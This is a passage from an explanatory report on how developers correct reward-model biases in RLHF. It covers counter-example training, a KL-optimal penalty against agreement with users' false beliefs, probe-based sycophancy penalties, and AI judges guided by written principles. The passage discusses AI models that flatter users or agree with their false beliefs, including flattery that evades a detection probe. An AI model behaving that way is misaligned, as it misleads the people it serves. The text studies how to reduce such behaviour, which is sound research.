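When an audit finds that a reward model favours a particular trait, the developer can add comparisons in which the answer with that trait loses. Bharadwaj and colleagues took pairs in which neither answer had the trait and asked GPT-4o to add it to the rejected answer. They kept the other answer as the winner, mixed in ordinary comparisons from Chatbot Arena, and trained the reward models further.

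After this training, the share of test pairs in which the reward models disagreed with the human majority, which the paper calls miscalibration, fell from 39.4% to 32.5%. Disagreement fell by 22.8 percentage points for vagueness, 17.1 for jargon and 3.4 for length. But it rose from 12.6% to 17.3% for lists and from 40.6% to 44.4% for sycophancy. The reward models had not favoured these two traits more than people did, so the new examples overcorrected for them. Scores on a general test of reward models barely changed.

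Overcorrection is likely because the trait always appears in the worse answer of each example. The reward model can therefore learn that lists are bad, when the aim was to teach it that they are irrelevant. Adding the trait to some of the better answers should reduce this problem. The experiment also stopped at the reward model, so it doesn't show whether a language model trained on the corrected reward would write differently.

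A developer who adds counter-examples to correct a bias in opinions must decide how many to add. If labellers chose X over Y in 300 of 500 comparisons, adding 167 in which Y wins would bring X's share down to 45%. The 45% target can't be derived from the original labels, so it has to come from a survey of the population or from the developer's own view of what the balance should be.

### Penalising agreement with false beliefs

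Shapira and colleagues derive a correction aimed only at sycophancy. Suppose a user states a false belief and a share p of the reference model's answers agree with it. As before, m₁ and m₀ are the average values of e^(r/β) for agreeing and correcting answers. After full optimisation, the ratio of agreeing to correcting answers is

p · m₁ / [(1 − p) · m₀]

Subtracting a penalty λ from the reward of each agreeing answer multiplies m₁ by e^(−λ/β). The ratio returns to p/(1 − p), its value before RLHF, when

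λ = β log(m₁ / m₀)

If m₁ is no larger than m₀, RLHF doesn't increase sycophancy and the penalty is zero. Among all models no more sycophantic than the reference, this penalty yields the one closest in KL divergence to the ordinary RLHF optimum, so it changes as little else as possible.

In the earlier example, half of the answers agree and score 1, while 95% of the corrections score 0 and 5% score 3. At β = 1, m₁ is 2.72 and m₀ is 1.95, so a penalty of 0.33 brings agreement back from 58% to 50%. At β = 0.5, no penalty is needed. A developer who changes the strength of optimisation therefore has to recalculate the penalty.

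The correction only prevents an increase in agreement with users' false beliefs. A reference model that already agrees with half of those beliefs would continue to do so. The method also requires identifying both whether an answer agrees with the user and whether the user is wrong, because penalising agreement with true beliefs would make the model worse. Calculating a penalty for every prompt would take a lot of computation, so Shapira and colleagues suggest a single average penalty for all prompts with false beliefs. They did not train a model with either version.

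The closest experiment is an earlier one by Papadatos and Freedman, who trained a linear probe, a simple classifier applied to a reward model's internal activity, to score each answer for sycophancy. They then subtracted a multiple of that score from the reward. They tested this by asking for feedback on 300 poems that the user claimed to like or dislike. Best-of-N selection with the ordinary reward made the feedback follow the user's opinion more closely as N rose to 32, while selection with the corrected reward made it follow the user's opinion less.

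This result supports the general idea of a penalty but doesn't test Shapira and colleagues' formula, because liking a poem isn't a false belief and Papadatos and Freedman set the size of the penalty by a rule of thumb. Choosing among 32 answers is also much weaker optimisation than reinforcement learning, which could teach a model to flatter in ways that the probe doesn't detect. Papadatos and Freedman acknowledge that probes can be brittle and leave the effect on general performance to later work.

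### Written principles and AI judges

Shapira and colleagues think their results support replacing human preferences with explicit rules or oversight by AI models, because a system that never learns from labellers can't inherit their biases. An AI judge's instructions are also easier to inspect than a labeller's tastes.

The AI judges that Bharadwaj and colleagues tested chose sycophantic answers far more often than people did, so replacing people with them would have made the labels more sycophantic. The judges had themselves been trained on feedback, so their choices may reflect the preferences of earlier labellers.

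The principles can themselves introduce bias. Under the social harmony guideline that Claude Opus wrote for Bhattacharjee and colleagues, the judge was supposed to reward answers that "avoid contentious corrections even when the user is factually wrong". The effect on the trained models was modest, with undeserved agreement on average 2 percentage points higher with the guidelines than with a neutral judge. The largest difference between a guideline and its opposite was 6 percentage points, for supportiveness.

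A developer could let the public write the principles. Sana and colleagues used 75 principles produced this way, through a process in which participants contributed 1,127 statements and cast 38,252 votes. This gives more people a say than having a company's policy team write the principles, but somebody still has to choose the participants and turn the votes into instructions, and a model still has to interpret them.

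An AI judge may also erase disagreement that human labels would have preserved. A consistent judge, asked whether the case for renting or buying is better, might choose X every time. X would then win 100% of the comparisons, up from 60% in the original pool, and full optimisation would remove Y at any value of β. To keep both answers, the developer would have to state in the principles that the question has no single right answer, and check that the judge applies them that way.
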